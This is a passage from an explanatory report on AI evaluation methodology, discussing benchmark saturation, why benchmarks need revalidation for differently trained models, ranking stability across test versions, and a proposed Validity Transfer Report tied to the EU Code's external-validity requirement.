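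The EvalEval Coalition (2026), in its summary of the saturation study, warns that governments often can't update rules that name particular benchmarks as quickly as those benchmarks become outdated. It considers saturation most harmful when a benchmark has known validity problems, because a high score then creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled.

### Validating a test again for each kind of model

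A model's score on a new test can also be misleading. *Measuring the Ruler* (Schmon, 2026) argues that a benchmark score supports a claim about a capability only if someone has validated the benchmark for the system being tested. The same score can justify different conclusions about two systems if their developers trained and tuned them differently.

For example, an evaluator who checked GSM8K only on the leading models would have concluded that its scores were reliable, and would have overestimated the models that lost up to 8 points on new problems.

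Schmon's examples include GSM8K, MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and HumanEval (a test of short programming tasks). In Schmon's view, saturation is evidence about whether the scores still mean what they used to, as well as a sign that harder questions are needed. *EvalSafetyGap* is more cautious, noting that saturation doesn't prove a benchmark invalid.

There is also evidence that model rankings largely carry over from one version of a test to another. Paul, in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* (2026), reports that rankings among comparable models stayed nearly the same on 264,761 paraphrased questions, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) above 0.9. Rankings also held between SWE-bench Verified and a successor, SWE-bench Pro, although scores fell from 93.9% to 77.8%.

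Paul concludes that ranking models requires only a reliable test, but that claims about their capability need evidence from outside the benchmark. Safety rules usually depend on how capable a model is, so an unchanged ranking is little help in applying them.

Paul also gives the example of a fall from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, but the two scores appear to come from different Gemini models. The survey's trend across the ARC-AGI tests likewise combined results from different systems.

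Evaluators can partly correct for different training histories by giving all the models the same practice before a test, which reduces the advantage of models that had already practised for it. In a comparison of 61 models on 24 benchmarks, this made the rankings much more consistent from one benchmark to another. The ranking then reflects what each model could do with training, so it suits a safety evaluator who worries that criminals will train a model further, but it is less useful for predicting how the model behaves as sold.

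#### The Validity Transfer Report

Schmon proposes that papers introducing a benchmark include a short Validity Transfer Report, which would state the assumptions behind applying the benchmark's results to other systems. For a hypothetical refusal test, the report might state that researchers had checked the scores against real misuse of chatbots, but not against misuse of models that can browse the web and run programs. A developer who wanted to use the test on a model with those abilities would know that the scores needed to be checked again.

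The EU Code already requires something similar from developers. Their evaluations must have *external validity*, meaning that the results are a suitable guide to how a model behaves outside the test. Developers can support this by documenting how the test differs from real use. The benchmark's creators would write a Validity Transfer Report, which developers could use as a starting point for their own documentation.

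It is hard to decide when two systems are different enough to need separate validation. Evaluators would never finish if they treated every update as a new system, but the report would add nothing if it treated all language models as the same system. Schmon's emphasis on training history suggests a rough answer. A smaller model can probably share its reference model's validation if the two were trained at the same time and in the same way, like Sonnet and Opus in the EU example. A model trained extensively on problems that resemble the benchmark probably can't, even if the same company made it and its scores are identical.
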